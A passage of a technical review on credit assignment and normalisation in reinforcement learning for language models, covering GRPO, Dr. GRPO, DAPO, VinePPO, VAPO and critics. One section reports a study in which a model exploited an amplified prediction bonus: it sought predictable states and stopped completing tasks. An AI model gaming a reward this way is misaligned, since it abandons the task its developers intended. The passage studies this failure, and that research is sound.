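where $\bar S_+$ and $\bar S_-$ are the mean log-probability gradients of the correct and wrong responses. They conclude that the standard deviation is the size of the update, so an evenly split group teaches the most. This is right for a single logit, where the difference in brackets is always 1. In a real network the difference is mostly noise, and a mean over one or two responses is noisier than a mean over many. If the response gradients are independent with expected squared length $v$, the squared length of the difference averages $v\big(\frac1k+\frac1{G-k}\big)$. Multiplying by $\hat\sigma^2$ gives $v/G$ for every group with mixed rewards. So when noise dominates, a group with one correct response moves the parameters about as far as an evenly split one.

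### Tiny reward differences become full-sized advantages

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards. Rewards of 0.01, 0, 0 and 0 produce the same advantages, 1.73 and −0.58, as rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. This is harmless when the only reward is a verifier's 1 or 0. But developers often add small bonuses to the main reward. When every response in a group fails, the rewards differ only by these bonuses, and the division can make the resulting advantages as large as those for a correct response.

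Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained Qwen3 models on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, with 10 points for success and 0 for failure. At every step the model also predicted its next observation and received a bonus of 0.1 times the change in its prediction score. These bonuses mostly cancel over an episode and add up to at most 0.1. The software normalised rewards over all the steps in a group, dividing by their spread. In groups where every attempt failed, this turned the bonuses into advantages of 5 to 9 in absolute value. Without the division, they stayed near 0.1.

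The model learned to seek out predictable situations. Its predictions became perfect, and it stopped completing tasks. The table shows success rates for the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over the last six evaluations.

| Prediction reward | Divide by standard deviation | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | Yes | 49.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 1.0% |
| Yes | Yes, with all-failure groups dropped | 39.6% |
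| Yes | No | 51.6% |
| No | No | 52.6% |

Lowering the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 did not help, because the division cancels the coefficient. Switching the division off after the collapse did not help either. Most rows are single runs, but sampling error of about 3 points cannot explain a fall from 50% to 1%. Training also collapsed in all eleven runs that kept this reward and the unmodified division. A random bonus with the same variance, which the model could not influence, reduced success to 23.4% without a complete collapse. Amplified noise therefore does damage by itself, but less than an amplified reward that the model can exploit.

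### Three ways to divide by length

Suppose a group contains two correct responses of 450 tokens each and two wrong ones, of 100 and 1,000 tokens. Both wrong responses have an advantage of −1. The table compares three divisors. The fixed one is based on a limit of 2,000 tokens per response.

| Rule | Divisor | Weight per token, 100-token answer | Weight per token, 1,000-token answer | Total weights |
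| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per-response averaging (GRPO) | 4 × own length | −0.0025 | −0.00025 | −0.25 and −0.25 |
| Per-token averaging | 2,000 tokens in the group | −0.0005 | −0.0005 | −0.05 and −0.5 |
| Fixed divisor | 4 × 2,000 | −0.000125 | −0.000125 | −0.0125 and −0.125 |

If one of two equally penalized wrong answers is ten times as long as the other, per-response averaging discourages each of its tokens only a tenth as strongly. The REINFORCE gradient gives tokens in both answers the same weight, and only a fixed divisor preserves this equal weighting both within and across groups. Per-token averaging preserves it within a group but gives each token less weight in groups with longer responses.

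Per-response averaging weights $S$ by $(R-b)/T$, so by the log-derivative trick it follows the gradient of the expected value of $(R-b)/T$, the advantage per token. With a baseline of 0.5, this value is −0.005 for the short wrong answer and −0.0005 for the long one. Training therefore moves probability from the short wrong answer to the long one, although both are equally wrong. Among correct answers, it favours the short ones.

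If the baseline equals the success rate $p$, the expected advantage per token is

$$p(1-p)\Big(\mathbb E\big[\tfrac1T\,\big|\,\text{correct}\big]-\mathbb E\big[\tfrac1T\,\big|\,\text{wrong}\big]\Big)$$

The two preferences have the same coefficient, so theory alone does not determine whether the average response gets longer. It does predict that wrong answers get longer relative to correct ones.

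Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) raised this objection in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, when many researchers saw growing response length as a sign that reasoning skills were emerging. Their method, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), stops dividing by the standard deviation and divides by a constant instead of each response's length. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with both methods. With GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward gains had slowed. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers on the test sets much shorter, while maintaining accuracy.

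The shorter wrong answers fit the prediction. Liu and colleagues removed both divisions at once, so the comparison does not measure the effect of each. But the standard deviation is the same for every response in a group, so dividing by it can't favour long answers over short ones to the same prompt. They also found division by response length in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's objective does not include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless.

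Removing a division also changes the size of the gradient, which makes the methods harder to compare. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that no longer dividing by the standard deviation shrinks advantages by nearly a factor of 3 when one of eight responses is correct, while no longer dividing by length enlarges the loss by a factor of 1,000 to 30,000. If half the responses are correct, the factor for the standard deviation is 2. The factor for length does not apply to Liu and colleagues' version, which still divides by a constant. Adam, the usual optimiser, cancels most of any constant factor because it scales its steps by the size of recent gradients.

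In a small replication, these divisions made little difference. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for 80 steps. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, and standard GRPO reached 52.6% in one. The gap is no larger than the spread between runs, and all the variants were still improving when training stopped. Such a short run is weak evidence about a bias that builds up as responses grow.

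*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, addresses a similar problem but uses per-token averaging. Very long responses often contain gibberish and repetition, which per-response averaging penalizes too weakly. *DAPO* added its changes one after another while training Qwen2.5-32B. Switching to per-token averaging raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 41% to 42%, but according to the paper, the main benefit was more stable training.

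*Balanced Aggregation* (2026) criticizes per-token averaging because the balance between positive and negative terms depends on response lengths. In the example above, the wrong answers contain 1,100 of the 2,000 tokens, so they have 55% of the total weight. The paper calls this a bias, but the REINFORCE gradient has the same imbalance and is correct on average, because extra tokens on one side don't by themselves push the policy in any direction. The imbalance could still affect how stable a noisy run is. The paper finds both averaging rules unsatisfactory and reports that their relative performance depends on the model.

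### Length weights that reduce variance

He et al. model the variance of a response's gradient as proportional to the response's length, $T_i$, and use length weights to reduce the variance of the average. They treat each response's gradient as an independent measurement of the same true gradient. The most precise average weights each measurement by the inverse of its variance, which here is proportional to $1/T_i$. Their method, VL Norm, weights responses in proportion to $1/T_i^{\alpha}$, with the sum of the weights held fixed. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives Dr. GRPO's length rule, and setting it to 1 gives the least variance. For two responses of 100 and 1,000 tokens, equal weights give a variance of 275 times the variance per token, and inverse-length weights reduce this to 91 times.

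The estimate is unbiased for every $\alpha$ only if the average gradient is the same for responses of every length. He and colleagues say it is unbiased for any $\alpha$, but this condition is not true in general. The two wrong answers are a counterexample. With $\alpha=1$, each token of the short one has ten times the weight of each token of the long one, as in GRPO. In a large batch the normalising total is nearly constant, so the method favours long wrong answers, which is the effect Liu and colleagues wanted to remove. The method reduces variance but introduces this bias, and a value of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is a compromise between lower variance and lower bias.

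### Groups in which every response gets the same reward

For rewards of 1 and 0, the probability of an equal-reward group, which yields no gradient, is

$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

*Where Groups Split* (2026) calculates a 66% chance that all eight responses to a prompt with a 5% success rate get the same reward. The next table extends the calculation, and its last row gives Bay and Yearick's averages for Big-Math. Swapping the success and failure rates gives the same result, so the row for 5% also applies to 95%.

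| Success rate | 8 responses | 16 responses | 64 responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | about 0% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% | about 0% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| All Big-Math prompts | 44% | 32% | 17% |

Llama-3.1-8B got the same result in all 64 attempts on 11.2% of the Big-Math problems. Bay and Yearick's conclusion that no group size would help with these problems is too strong, because a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem still fails all 64 attempts about half the time.

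Groups whose responses all receive the same reward waste computation, but they don't bias the leave-one-out gradient. With eight responses per group and a success rate of 5%, about a third of groups have mixed rewards. Only these groups contribute to the prompt's gradient, so their average update is about three times the average over all groups.

Mishra and colleagues argue that GRPO's gradient fades as the spread of rewards shrinks, but their derivation leaves out the division by the standard deviation. With the division, the squared advantages in every mixed group (one with both successes and failures) add up to the group size $G$, however small the spread. The signal from a single mixed group therefore doesn't fade gradually, though mixed groups become rarer as a prompt's success rate approaches 0% or 100%.

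### Why the exact gradient also vanishes

Larger groups don't solve the whole problem, because the exact gradient also becomes small when rewards hardly vary. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that for rewards between −1 and 1,

$$\lVert\nabla_\theta V(x)\rVert\le 6\,T\,\gamma\,\operatorname{std}(R\mid x)^{2/3}$$

Here $\gamma$ measures how strongly the parameters can affect the logits. The bound applies no matter how low the expected reward is, so if a model almost always gives equally bad responses, the gradient provides very little signal for improving it.

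A tighter bound follows from results earlier in this report. Since $S$ averages zero, the gradient equals $\mathbb E[(R-V(x))S]$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\lVert\nabla_\theta V(x)\rVert\le\operatorname{std}(R\mid x)\,\sqrt{\mathbb E\lVert S\rVert^2}\le\gamma\sqrt T\,\operatorname{std}(R\mid x)$$

The last step uses the fact that the expected squared norms of the token gradients add up, and that each is at most $\gamma^2$.

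Adam does not solve the problem for these prompts, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch and leaves their share of it small. GRPO instead divides each prompt's advantages by the standard deviation of that prompt's rewards. In large groups, this cancels the standard deviation in the tighter bound, so it fixes the problem when the rewards are just on a small scale. It helps less when good responses are rare. With a single logit, it changes the average gradient from $p(1-p)$ to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which still approaches zero as $p$ does. A finite group must also contain at least one correct response, because otherwise its advantages are all zero.

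Razin and colleagues studied GPT-2 and T5-base on GRUE, a benchmark with seven text-generation datasets. In three of them, many inputs had almost no spread in reward even though their average reward was poor. Reinforcement learning with PPO improved the reward on these inputs much less than on others. Higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and a bonus for more random output were not enough to fix this.

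A short round of supervised fine-tuning worked better. Demonstrations can contain responses that the model would almost never sample, and the fine-tuning gradient doesn't depend on the spread of rewards. On some datasets, fine-tuning on demonstrations for only 1% of the inputs let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it achieved with demonstrations for all of them.

### Finding prompts with mixed rewards

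DAPO uses dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose responses all have the same reward and draws more prompts until the batch is full of groups with mixed rewards. In its experiments, a batch had 512 prompts with 16 responses each. Dynamic sampling was the last change added, and it raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any single change.

The number of extra responses that dynamic sampling needs depends on how many groups it discards. If 32% of groups have equal rewards, as on Big-Math with 16 responses per group, filling a batch takes about 1.5 times as many responses. Comparing accuracy at the same number of training steps therefore favours dynamic sampling. *DAPO* argues that dynamic sampling need not slow training, because generation time depends mainly on the few longest responses, and reports that it reached the same accuracy sooner. The argument applies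 to systems that wait for every response to finish before they update the model.

Replacing discarded groups with other prompts doesn't change how much hard prompts count relative to easy ones. A hard prompt enters the batch less often, but when it does, its average gradient is larger by the same factor. On average, dynamic sampling is equivalent to GRPO with a larger batch. In contrast, redrawing eight responses to the *same* prompt until their rewards differ would roughly triple the weight of a prompt with 5% success.

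Bay and Yearick's simulation appears to work in this second way. It has 6,000 prompts, each with its own logit, and groups of eight. GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts to 99% in 150 steps, compared with 88% for Dr. GRPO. Resampling was fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. This is weak evidence about language models, because the simulated prompts share no parameters. At the same learning rate, GRPO also takes steps at least twice as large as Dr. GRPO's, because it divides by the reward spread, which is at most 0.5.

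Choosing prompts in advance could avoid generating samples that would later be discarded. *Where Groups Split* proposes a probe, a small predictor, to estimate which prompts will produce mixed rewards. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (Kim, Ho and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the prompts for instruction following, where a language model scores responses against a list of criteria. At the start of each pass through the data, a tutor model compares two responses to every prompt. If they are equally good, the tutor adds a requirement to the prompt and a matching criterion to the list.

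With Qwen3-1.7B as the policy and Qwen3-8B as the tutor, this raised the average score on three benchmarks to 51.96, compared with 50.51 for training on fixed prompts and 49.12 before training. The best competing methods reached 51.04. The reported uncertainty covers repeated evaluations but not repeated training runs, so the lead over those methods is tentative. Adding requirements can only make prompts harder, so it doesn't help with prompts on which every response already fails.

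### Should hard prompts get more responses?

Another option is to keep all the prompts and vary the group size. Bay and Yearick calculate that for GRPO's average gradient to reach 95% of its large-group value, it needs 11 responses per prompt at a success rate of 50%, 36 at 10% and 69 at 5%. They conclude that a uniform group size gives too many responses to prompts of medium difficulty and too few to very hard and very easy ones.

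This conclusion depends on taking the arcsine objective as the target. If the aim is instead to raise the average success rate, the leave-one-out gradient is unbiased for any group size, so group size can be chosen to reduce noise. When $\lVert S\rVert^2$ is similar across prompts and unrelated to the reward, a prompt's gradient variance is roughly proportional to $p(1-p)/G$. For a fixed total number of responses, the variance is lowest when $G$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so prompts of medium difficulty should get *more* responses than hard ones.

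Suppose we divide 16 responses between a medium prompt with a 50% success rate and a hard one with 5%. Giving the medium prompt 11 and the hard one 5 makes the variance 13% lower than an even split does. The split that maximises the expected number of mixed groups gives the medium prompt 6 and the hard one 10, but it raises that number only from an even split's 1.33 to 1.37. Bay and Yearick's simulation used eight responses for every prompt, so it does not test either allocation.

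## Do value estimates for partial responses assign credit better?

The value function is the expected reward given the response so far, so unlike the earlier baselines, it can differ between a response that is going well and one that has already gone wrong. With exact values, each token's credit would no longer include noise from the other tokens. In practice, the values have to be estimated, either with a trained critic or by sampling continuations of the response.

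### How PPO turns values into advantages

Let $v_t$ be the critic's estimate of the value after $t$ tokens, so $v_0$ is its estimate for the prompt alone. With a single reward at the end and no discounting, the estimated advantage of one token is

$$\delta_t=v_t-v_{t-1}\ \text{ for } t<T,\qquad \delta_T=R-v_{T-1}$$

PPO usually combines these differences by generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which adds the later ones with shrinking weights:

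$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}\lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda=0$ only $\delta_t$ remains, and the credit for every token except the last comes entirely from the critic. At $\lambda=1$ the intermediate estimates cancel, which leaves $R-v_{t-1}$, the full reward minus the value of the prefix. For values in between, rearranging the sum gives

$$\hat A_t=\lambda^{T-t}R+(1-\lambda)\sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1}\lambda^l v_{t+l}\;-\;v_{t-1}$$

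The first two terms form a weighted average of the final reward and the critic's later estimates. With the common setting $\lambda=0.95$, the next 14 estimates get about half of the weight. For a token 100 steps before the end, the final reward has a weight of $0.95^{100}\approx0.006$, so nearly all of that token's credit comes from the critic's estimates. Most reasoning responses are much longer than 100 tokens. The credit assignment survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) gives lengths of about 500 tokens for grade-school problems and an average of about 23,000 for DeepSeek-R1 on AIME 2025.

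The decay matters less if a whole conversational turn counts as one step. *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains dialogue agents this way with $\lambda=0.95$, so a reward 20 turns away still has a weight of 0.36, before any discounting. It also shows that a single group baseline adds variance whenever dialogues at the same turn have different values. This is the reward offset described earlier, now arising at every state. With Qwen2.5-7B, the agents achieved 52.3% of their social goals on average, compared with 48.6% for an earlier method trained with GRPO. *SocialRL* also scores every turn on six criteria, so the gain may not come from the critic.

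### Variance against bias

With a perfect critic, $\lambda=0$ gives the exact advantages, and any higher setting only adds noise from later tokens. Because token advantages are uncorrelated, the noise is easy to calculate:

$$\mathbb E[\hat A_t^2]=\sum_{k\ge t}\lambda^{2(k-t)}\,\mathbb E[A_k^2]$$

In the earlier three-step chain with a mistake at step 2, the correct first step has an exact advantage of +0.128. With $\lambda=0.95$ applied to whole steps, its estimate is 0.128 − 0.95 × 0.640 = −0.48, almost as bad as the −0.512 under uniform credit. When $\lambda=0.95$ is applied to tokens, mistakes hundreds of tokens later barely affect a token's estimate, but mistakes just after it still do.

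The choice of $\lambda$ depends on how accurate the critic is. At $\lambda=1$, the gradient is unbiased even if the critic is wrong, because $v_{t-1}$ depends only on text before the token. At lower $\lambda$, $\hat A_t$ also includes estimates made after the token, and errors in those estimates count as if they were rewards, which can bias the gradient.

A critic that accounts only for the difficulty of the prompt predicts the same value for every prefix. At $\lambda=1$, it gives every token equal credit. At $\lambda=0.95$, it gives the last few dozen tokens most of the credit and the beginning almost none. The table shows both extremes for the response of 1,001 coin flips, in which one token decides the reward.

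| $\lambda$ | Variance: perfect critic, decisive token last | Share of the true gradient kept: prompt-only critic, decisive token first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 62.5 | 100% |
| 0.95 | 0.58 | about 0% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% |

### How much trained critics know

Real critics can be close to the prompt-only case early in a response. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) applied a frozen critic to prefixes of 1,024 responses, eight for each of 128 problems. It measured how often the critic scored a response that turned out correct above one that turned out wrong, where 50% is chance. Across all problems the figure was already 96% after 256 tokens. But this mostly reflects the difference between easy and hard problems, as the comparison within problems shows:

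| Tokens seen | Ranking accuracy within a problem | Share of score variance between problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | 53% | 99.6% |
| 1,024 | 60% | 98.2% |
| 2,048 | 65% | 95.5% |
| 4,096 | 84% | 90.5% |

Only 46 problems had both correct and wrong responses. The critic's ranking at 256 tokens could also be at chance level even if its estimates are accurate. If the policy has not yet made any choice that affects the outcome, all eight prefixes have the same value, and no critic could rank them better than chance. A fair test has to compare the critic's estimates with the true values.

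Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *VinePPO*. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B with PPO on MATH and estimated the true value of partial responses by sampling 256 continuations from each. They also sampled five possible next steps at a given point in a response and checked whether the critic gave the highest value to the best one. For most of training, it did so close to 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance. The share of its predictions within 0.05 of the true value rose slowly to 65%, and its errors were larger towards the end of the reasoning.

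Explained variance, a standard check, would not have revealed the problem. The critics explained 70% to 90% of the variance in value, which Kazemnejad and colleagues read as a sign of proper training, but a critic can score well on this measure just by distinguishing hard problems from easy ones. The ranking test also has a weakness. Most steps hardly change the chance of success, and when all five candidates are equally good, there is no best one to find.

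### VinePPO replaces the critic with samples

VinePPO estimates a value directly. It splits each response into reasoning steps, at line breaks or punctuation, and gives the text up to each boundary back to the policy as a prompt. The policy samples $K$ continuations, and their mean reward is the value estimate:

$$\hat V(x,y_{<t})=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}R_k$$

The estimates are unbiased for any $K$. The advantage of a step is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it, and every token in the step gets that advantage. For example, one problem defined $f(x)=2x-3$ and $g(f(x))=5-4x$ and asked for $g(4)$. One step in the response set out to calculate $f(4)$ when it needed the $x$ for which $f(x)=4$. VinePPO gave that step an advantage of −0.6 and every other step 0.

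Kazemnejad and colleagues trained RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH and GSM8K, with nine continuations per boundary and responses of at most 1,024 tokens. VinePPO had the highest test accuracy for both models on both datasets, ahead of PPO, GRPO, RLOO and two methods without reinforcement learning. Its lead was larger on MATH, the harder dataset. It also generalised better, with higher test accuracy than the other methods at the same training accuracy.

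| On MATH | RhoMath 1.1B | DeepSeekMath 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, seconds per training step | 80 | 312 |
| VinePPO, seconds per training step | 380 | 583 |
| Reduction in steps to reach PPO's best accuracy | 9 times | 2.8 times |
| Reported reduction in time | 3.0 times | 1.51 times |

These figures are consistent for the larger model. For the smaller one, taking a ninth as many steps, each 4.75 times as long, would cut the total time by a factor of only 1.9, unless the early steps were much faster than average. VinePPO also saves the memory needed for the critic and its optimiser, which is 112 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model.

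VinePPO differs from PPO in its advantage formula as well as in the accuracy of its values. Kazemnejad and colleagues, like Ahmadian and colleagues in *Back to Basics*, found that PPO worked best with $\lambda=1$. At that setting, PPO's advantage is $R-v_{t-1}$, which includes all the credit of later tokens. VinePPO removes that credit by subtracting each value from the next. Its gain over PPO therefore comes from both the better values and the different formula. This does not weaken the case for finer credit, but the gain does not measure the critic's inaccuracy alone. The critic's poor ranking may be why $\lambda=1$ worked best, because at that setting the critic only supplies a baseline.

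### The error of a sampled value

If a partial response succeeds with probability $p$, the mean reward of $K$ continuations has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat V)=\frac{p(1-p)}{K}$$

At $p=0.5$, the standard error of a value estimate is 0.17 with nine continuations and 0.03 with 256. An advantage is computed from two estimates, so its standard error with nine continuations is about 0.24, which is larger than most of the advantages in the three-step chain. Estimating the first step's advantage of +0.128 with a standard error half that size would take about 117 continuations from each boundary.

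Some of the advantages in the paper may be errors of this kind. In one response about adding fractions, two consecutive steps got advantages of −0.3 and +0.4, although Kazemnejad and colleagues judge neither step to be a real mistake or insight. If the value estimate between the two steps were too low, it would produce this pattern by lowering the first advantage and raising the second.

Training can tolerate such errors because they average out, so the relevant comparison is with the noise of uniform credit. For a step that has no effect when the success rate is 50%, uniform credit gives a weight with a mean square of 0.25. VinePPO, with nine continuations per boundary, reduces this to 2 × 0.25/9 ≈ 0.056, or 4.5 times less. With one continuation per boundary, the mean square would be 0.5, twice that of uniform credit. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested one, three and nine continuations and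 found that more worked better, though small numbers already worked well. The sampling error is close to zero when the outcome is nearly certain, as it often is late in a response.

The extra samples could instead have been used as more training responses. For a response of ten steps, nine continuations from each boundary use about as many tokens as 45 complete responses, if continuations average half the full length. Averaging over 46 responses with uniform credit divides the noise by 46, far more than 4.5, so VinePPO reduces noise less per generated token. It can still take less time, because the continuations need no gradient computation and modern inference software generates many of them in parallel. On the 7-billion-parameter model, a training step took only 1.9 times as long as with PPO. However, GRPO and RLOO were not given the same number of extra samples to use as training responses.

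### Sharing the cost in a tree

VinePPO discards its continuations after scoring them, whereas tree-shaped sampling also trains on them. The policy generates the start of a response, branches into several continuations, and branches again further on. Each path from the root to a leaf is a complete response, and the mean reward of the leaves below a branch point estimates the value at that point.

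Suppose responses have 900 tokens and the tree splits in two at the start, then every branch splits in two again after 300 and 600 tokens. The tree's eight complete responses require 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 segments of 300 tokens, or 4,200 tokens, while eight separate responses would require 7,200. At each split, the difference between the mean rewards of the two branches indicates which choice was better, so credit can be assigned to each segment without sampling extra continuations.

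The saving has a price, because responses that share a beginning are not independent. If $\sigma_1^2$, $\sigma_2^2$ and $\sigma_3^2$ are the parts of the reward's variance that arise in the three segments, the mean reward of the tree has variance

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{2}+\frac{\sigma_2^2}{4}+\frac{\sigma_3^2}{8}$$

With equal parts, the eight responses estimate the prompt's value only as well as 3.4 independent responses would. The value estimates near the leaves are also rough, since each uses only two responses. A tree therefore works best if it branches where the policy's choices matter, but those places are hard to identify in advance.

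### Repairing the critic

The other response to VinePPO's findings is to train critics better, which was worth trying because PPO failed so badly on long reasoning. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report in *VAPO* that ordinary PPO reached only 5% on AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-32B, as responses shrank until the model answered without reasoning.

They give two causes. The first is how the critic is initialised. PPO's critic often starts as a copy of the reward model, which learned to score finished responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. The critic's estimates then rise as the response grows, whatever its quality, which makes advantages too high. The second is the training target. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) gives the usual target as the GAE advantage plus the critic's current estimate. By the rearranged formula above, this target is a weighted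 average of later estimates and the final reward. With $\lambda=0.95$, the target for a prefix 100 tokens from the end comes almost entirely from the critic's own predictions.

VAPO changes the value estimates in three ways. The first two changes come from VC-PPO, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes as a remedy for the collapse in response length.

- **Value pretraining** trains the critic on actual rewards, with the policy held fixed, before the policy starts to learn. VAPO does this for 50 steps.
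- **Decoupled GAE** uses $\lambda=1$ for the critic's target, which makes the target the final reward, and a lower $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages.
- **Length-adaptive GAE** sets the policy's $\lambda$ to $1-1/(0.05\,T)$ for a response of $T$ tokens, which is 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000.

VAPO also adopts several of *DAPO*'s changes, samples 16 responses per prompt, and adds an imitation loss that trains on correct responses as if they were demonstrations. Yue and colleagues removed the components one at a time:

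| Method | AIME 2024, average of 32 attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without value pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without decoupled GAE | 33 |
| VAPO without length-adaptive GAE | 45 |
| DAPO | 50 |
| VAPO without the imitation loss | 54 |
| VAPO | 60 |

The first two repairs clearly matter, since removing either one makes using a critic worse than having none. The full method peaked at 60 to 61 in three repeated runs, so its lead over DAPO is probably not luck. It is less clear how much of that lead comes from finer credit assignment, because VAPO also uses an imitation loss that DAPO lacks. Without that loss, VAPO's lead shrinks from 10 points to 4. VAPO matched DAPO's score with 60% as many updates, but each update also requires training a second network.

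The adaptive $\lambda$ does less than its description suggests. The reach of the final reward grows with the response, but only to about 5% of its length. At the first token of a long response, the reward's weight is still about $e^{-20}$, or two in a billion. Credit for the opening therefore still depends on the critic, and VAPO's success there requires the critic to have learned something useful. The case for adapting $\lambda$ also rests on the critic's errors, because with a perfect value model $\lambda=0$ would be the best choice at every length. Yue and colleagues argue instead that a fixed $\lambda$ suits responses of different lengths badly even if the value model is perfect.

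In recent work on critics, *TPPO* (2026) focuses on how the value changes between successive states, because those changes determine how credit differs from one token to the next.

### Reading values from the policy's hidden states

A policy computes a hidden state, a long vector of numbers, for every token it processes. If these vectors contain information about the likely outcome, a second large network may not be needed to predict it. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) use a linear regression to predict the expected reward for a prompt. Its inputs are hidden states from the end of the prompt and the end of the reasoning, and the average uncertainty of the policy's next-token distributions.

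The method, POISE, samples two responses to each prompt and uses the hidden states of one to predict the baseline for the other. This keeps each baseline independent of the response it is used for. When Choi and colleagues used a response's own hidden states instead, the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks fell from 50.1% to 40.7%. By the end of the reasoning, the hidden states can reveal whether the answer is right, so a baseline predicted from them may cancel some of the reward that the response earned.

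In the main comparison, all methods used the same amount of computation to train on six kinds of task. The scores are averages over 17 benchmarks.

| Method | Responses per prompt | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | – | 50.2 | 34.8 |
| RLOO | 2 | 56.4 | 48.3 |
| DAPO | 8 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| POISE | 2 | 58.1 | 49.9 |

POISE beats both critic-free methods by 1.4 to 2.0 points. However, RLOO is weakest with two responses, and the shrinkage baseline of Zeng and colleagues would have been a stronger comparison for the same compute.

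These results provide little evidence about credit within a response, because POISE predicts one value per prompt and gives every token the same advantage. Choi and colleagues list token-level credit as future work. Their comparison with PPO is more informative. On the mathematics benchmarks, PPO with a full-size critic that estimates a value at every token scored 49.3%, slightly below POISE, so in that setting a token-level critic gave no advantage over a good baseline for the whole response.

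*Hista and Numca* (2026) uses hidden states to value partial responses. Its Hista method averages the known rewards of sampled responses, giving more weight to those whose hidden states are closer to that of the partial response. This needs neither a critic nor further samples, but it assumes that similar hidden states lead to similar outcomes. The paper's other method, Numca, finds milestones in the text and needs outside knowledge of what counts as a milestone.

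### Does re-feeding a prefix restore the original state?

VinePPO assumes that giving the policy a partial response as a new prompt restores the policy's earlier state. During generation, the software stores intermediate results for every token in the KV cache. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) explains that re-feeding the partial response should recreate this cache, because in a standard transformer the stored results for a token depend only on that token and earlier ones. On real hardware, however, the re-fed partial response gives slightly different logits, because rounding errors depend on the order of additions, which changes with how the software groups its work.

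Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured how re-feeding affects credit estimates. At tokens where the policy's two best options were close, he estimated credit as the success rate after the sampled token minus the success rate after the alternative, usually with four continuations for each. He made each estimate three times with the same random seeds, once from the original cache, once from that cache again as a control, and once from the re-fed text. In the main run, which used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, re-feeding changed the sign of the estimate or moved it to or from zero in 33.8% of cases, compared with 15.1% for the control. Across six configurations and three models, the gap between re-feeding and the control was 14 to 28 percentage points. The gap disappeared when he used software that always adds numbers in the same order.

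The shared seeds explain much of the gap. Resuming from the cache with the same seeds tends to reproduce the same continuations, but a tiny change in the logits can produce different ones, so re-feeding acts partly like a new random draw. Four continuations are too few to determine the sign of one token's credit. If both options succeeded half the time, two estimates with fresh seeds would disagree in about 71% of comparable cases, even from an identical cache.

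For training, the average matters more, and re-feeding shifted it by only −0.011, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. VinePPO's gradient should therefore be safe. Methods that use a threshold to pick out "critical" tokens are more vulnerable. In the main run, the overlap between the tokens selected after re-feeding and the original selection was 0.68 (1 would be identical), compared with 0.84 for the control. Matteson tested only GSM8K, one version of one inference program and one type of processor. He discloses that he develops a tool for saving decoder states, although the remedy he prefers is deterministic software written by others.

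In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026), each of six models wrote the same 30 tokens with a cache as with full recomputation, always choosing the most probable token. In Matteson's similar test over 32 tokens, the text diverged at 22.8% of points after re-feeding and at 7.9% in the control. The results are compatible because Matteson chose starting points where the decision between tokens was close, so a small change was most likely to change the text.

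Apart from numerical problems, re-feeding can fail if the text does not determine the model's state. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes an architecture that also passes the previous token's hidden state into the next step. Ordinary re-feeding omits this hidden state, though three passes over the text recovered the cache well enough to predict the same most probable token in 99.88% of positions. A more practical obstacle for agents that use tools, Zhang notes, is that restoring the conversation does not restore the files, web pages and programs the agent has already changed. Sampling a fair continuation therefore also requires a copy of the environment as it was at that moment.

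## Can credit be spread over tokens or steps by other signals?

Value estimates require a trained critic or many extra samples. Other methods divide credit among tokens using a signal that is easier to obtain, such as a judge's rating of each step or the model's uncertainty at each token. Few of these signals measure how much each token changed the chance of success, so most of these methods change the average gradient as well as its noise.

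### What token weights do to the average gradient

The simplest rule multiplies the sequence-level advantage by a weight for each token:

$$\hat g_w=A\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t\,s_t$$

If $w_t$ depends only on the text before token $t$, the credit from other tokens still averages zero, for the reasons given earlier, and

$$\mathbb E[w_tA\,s_t]=\mathbb E[w_tA_t\,s_t]$$

Each weight multiplies its position's average contribution to the gradient. If every prefix had its own logits, these positive weights would change how fast each logit learns but not the direction in which it moves. In a real network the positions share parameters, so the weights also affect the outcome when two positions push those parameters in different directions.

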